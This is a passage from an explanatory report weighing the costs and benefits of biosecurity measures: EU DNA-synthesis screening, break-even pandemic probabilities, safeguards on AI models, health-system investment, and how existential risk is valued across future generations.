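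DNA suppliers would spend another €270 million a year on screening and researchers €69 million on compliance. Public administration would cost less than €20 million. Altogether, ordering DNA would become about 20% more expensive, but DNA is usually under 1% of a research budget. Some of these estimates are probably too high. RAND assumes it costs €100 to check the customer behind each flagged order, while some companies report paying $20. Gradual damage to European innovation could raise the total, but RAND doesn't fully estimate its cost.

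A mandate would also send some attackers elsewhere. In RAND's model, some people don't know about screening, while others do and try several times to get round it. About 65% of attacks would still go ahead under the mandate, mostly with material from foreign suppliers. The €4.1 billion estimate therefore already accounts for much of this displacement.

Weak screening policies achieve little because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. If an attacker tries five suppliers at random, the chance that all five refuse is only 3% when half of suppliers screen, 33% when 80% do, and 77% when 95% do, so adding screening helps far more when most suppliers already screen.

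RAND assumes that attackers who run out of options give up. Some might turn to bombs or poisons instead, but this would reduce the benefit only slightly, because hardly any other weapon available to a small group could kill as many people as a pandemic. RAND also leaves out the chance that police catch someone during a failed attempt, which makes its estimate of the benefit too low.

### A break-even probability

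An official can avoid choosing between forecasts by asking how low the probability would have to be for the measure to stop being worthwhile. For a measure that prevents only one kind of event,

break-even probability = yearly cost / (share of events prevented × value of the harm per event).

RAND calculates that its mandate would still break even in 2036 if the chance of a COVID-sized pandemic were 0.06% a year in 2027, instead of 1%. The threshold is low partly because the mandate would also prevent smaller outbreaks, attacks on farming and local incidents. RAND's figures imply that preventing these would be worth roughly €0.7 billion in 2036, when the mandate would cost about €1 billion.

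The 0.06% figure is not directly comparable with the published forecasts, which are for smaller epidemics. Righetti's average death toll of 2.5 million is a sixth of COVID-19's 15 million, so dividing each forecast by six gives a rough correction.

| Forecast | Published, per year | COVID-sized equivalent | Above 0.06%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experts, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 0.25% | Yes |
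| Righetti, with AI coaching | 1.05% | 0.18% | Yes |
| Righetti's reviewers, with AI coaching | 0.6% | 0.10% | Yes |
| Survey experts, baseline | 0.3% | 0.05% | Just below |
| Forecasters after the 2025 laboratory trial | 0.2% | 0.03% | No |
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 0.025% | No |

Someone who thinks AI has made attackers more capable, or soon will, can support the mandate without deciding whether the risk is 0.6% or 1.5%. For someone who accepts the baseline forecasts, the decision is close, and RAND's threshold is falsely reassuring.

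The table probably understates the case for screening, because these forecasts are medians and a cost-benefit calculation should use the mean. The median and upper quartile of the 77 forecasters' answers before the trial results imply a mean of at least 0.32%, and the actual mean was probably much higher. Righetti's range for the toll also excludes most of the probability of a pandemic worse than COVID-19.

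RAND gives break-even values for other inputs. The mandate's costs would exceed its benefits if fewer than 20% of those it covers complied, if a large pandemic cost the EU less than €1 trillion (RAND assumes €12–28 trillion), or if more than 11% of research stopped or left the EU. RAND expects 0.6% of research to stop or leave, so even a large error in that estimate wouldn't change its conclusion. The probability of a pandemic is the input most open to dispute.

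### Safeguards on AI models, and defences against any pandemic

Righetti recommends targeted safeguards on AI models, such as filtering out dangerous answers, removing hazardous material from training data, and limiting who gets access. He compares them to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars. Neither he nor the survey estimates what the safeguards would cost. Models would also refuse some requests from legitimate scientists, and the survey's package requires companies to keep the weights of frontier models private, which would deprive researchers and businesses of models they could run and adapt themselves. If the whole package cost less than $8.5 billion a year, it would pay for itself even if every epidemic it prevented were of the smallest size that counts.

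Adding up the benefits of separate measures would overstate their combined benefit. Suppose that safeguards on AI models would stop 50% of attacks and screening 35%, and that each is as effective against the attacks the other misses as against attacks overall. Together they would stop 1 − 0.5 × 0.65 = 67.5% of attacks, not 85%, so screening would add only 17.5 percentage points to what the safeguards achieve. An analysis of screening that assumed no other safeguards would credit it with 35 points, twice what it adds, and would set its break-even probability correspondingly too low.

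Early detection, cleaner indoor air and protective equipment also work against natural pandemics, so their value depends much less on forecasts about AI. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. A measure that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 25,000 lives a year, about twice the number of deaths that Righetti thinks capable AI would add.

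*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* builds on a World Bank estimate for bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, which would help countries detect outbreaks. The Bank estimated that this would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. The paper extends the cost to about $250 billion over a century, or $2.5 billion a year. If the programme also prevented 20% of pandemic deaths, it would save 500,000 lives a year at about $5,000 each. That is probably too optimistic, since better health systems are more likely to stop small outbreaks than the rare huge ones that cause most of the deaths. But even if the programme were 100 times less effective, it would cost only $500,000 per life saved, far below the $10 million at which US agencies value a life.

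### Counting future generations

Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same programme to value the prevention of extinction. Their formula is

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They assume that R is 20% for ordinary biological attacks but only 1% for extinction, because someone trying to kill everyone would design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

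The result depends mainly on L, the number of life-years lost if humanity goes extinct. They assume that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, and round the total to 10^16 life-years. With their survey model's 2% chance of extinction per century, the cost is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or about 12 cents per life-year. The table shows how the results from their three risk models change when they discount future costs and benefits at a fixed annual rate.

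| Risk model | No discounting | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries commonly regard a treatment as good value if it costs less than $100,000 per year of healthy life. Without discounting, every model puts the programme's cost well below that threshold. With discounting, only the survey model does, and it is based on guesses by people at a conference. The programme would be even less cost-effective against small attacks, at $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year for those that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people and far more for smaller ones.

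Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate that, with discounting, reducing extinction risk is good value if that risk exceeds 0.01% a year. Whether it does depends on whose estimate is used. Ord's is equivalent to 0.034% a year and the tournament's biorisk experts' to 0.013%, both above the threshold. The superforecasters' is 0.00013%, about 80 times lower than the threshold. The assumed 1% reduction in risk is also a guess. If the true reduction were 0.1%, the threshold would rise to 0.1% a year, above all of these estimates.

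In separate work on the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad objects that calculations like this ignore background risk. Preventing one extinction doesn't secure 1.6 million years of life if something else is likely to end humanity soon afterwards. Suppose the total risk from all causes is a constant 10% per century. The expected number of further centuries is then 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9, rather than 16,000. That is 9 × 10^12 life-years, about 1,100 times fewer than the paper's figure, and it raises the power-law model's cost from $18–$50 to about $20,000–$55,000 per life-year. The objection is strongest against people who think existential risk is high, because the more dangerous they believe the future to be, the less there is to gain from removing one danger.

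The usual reply, which Ord has defended, is that the danger is temporary, and that humanity might become much safer after a few risky centuries, through better institutions or settlements beyond Earth. Thorstad doubts this because the risk would have to fall enormously and stay low for thousands of centuries, and he sees little evidence that it will. But defenders don't need to be confident, since even a 1% chance of reaching a safe future of 16,000 centuries adds 160 expected centuries to the 9, which makes survival nearly 20 times as valuable. The conclusion then depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and a probability of one in a million would add almost nothing.

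Another reply is to count only people alive today. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that even on that basis, standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more than governments now spend. In an extinction, the 8 billion people now alive would lose about 400 billion life-years, at the 50 years per person that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for smaller disasters. That is 25,000 times less than the 10^16 life-years they use for extinction, which include future generations. The cost per life-year saved then rises to $3,000–$125,000 in the survey model, which is mostly good value, and to $450,000–$1.25 million in the power-law model, which is not good value.
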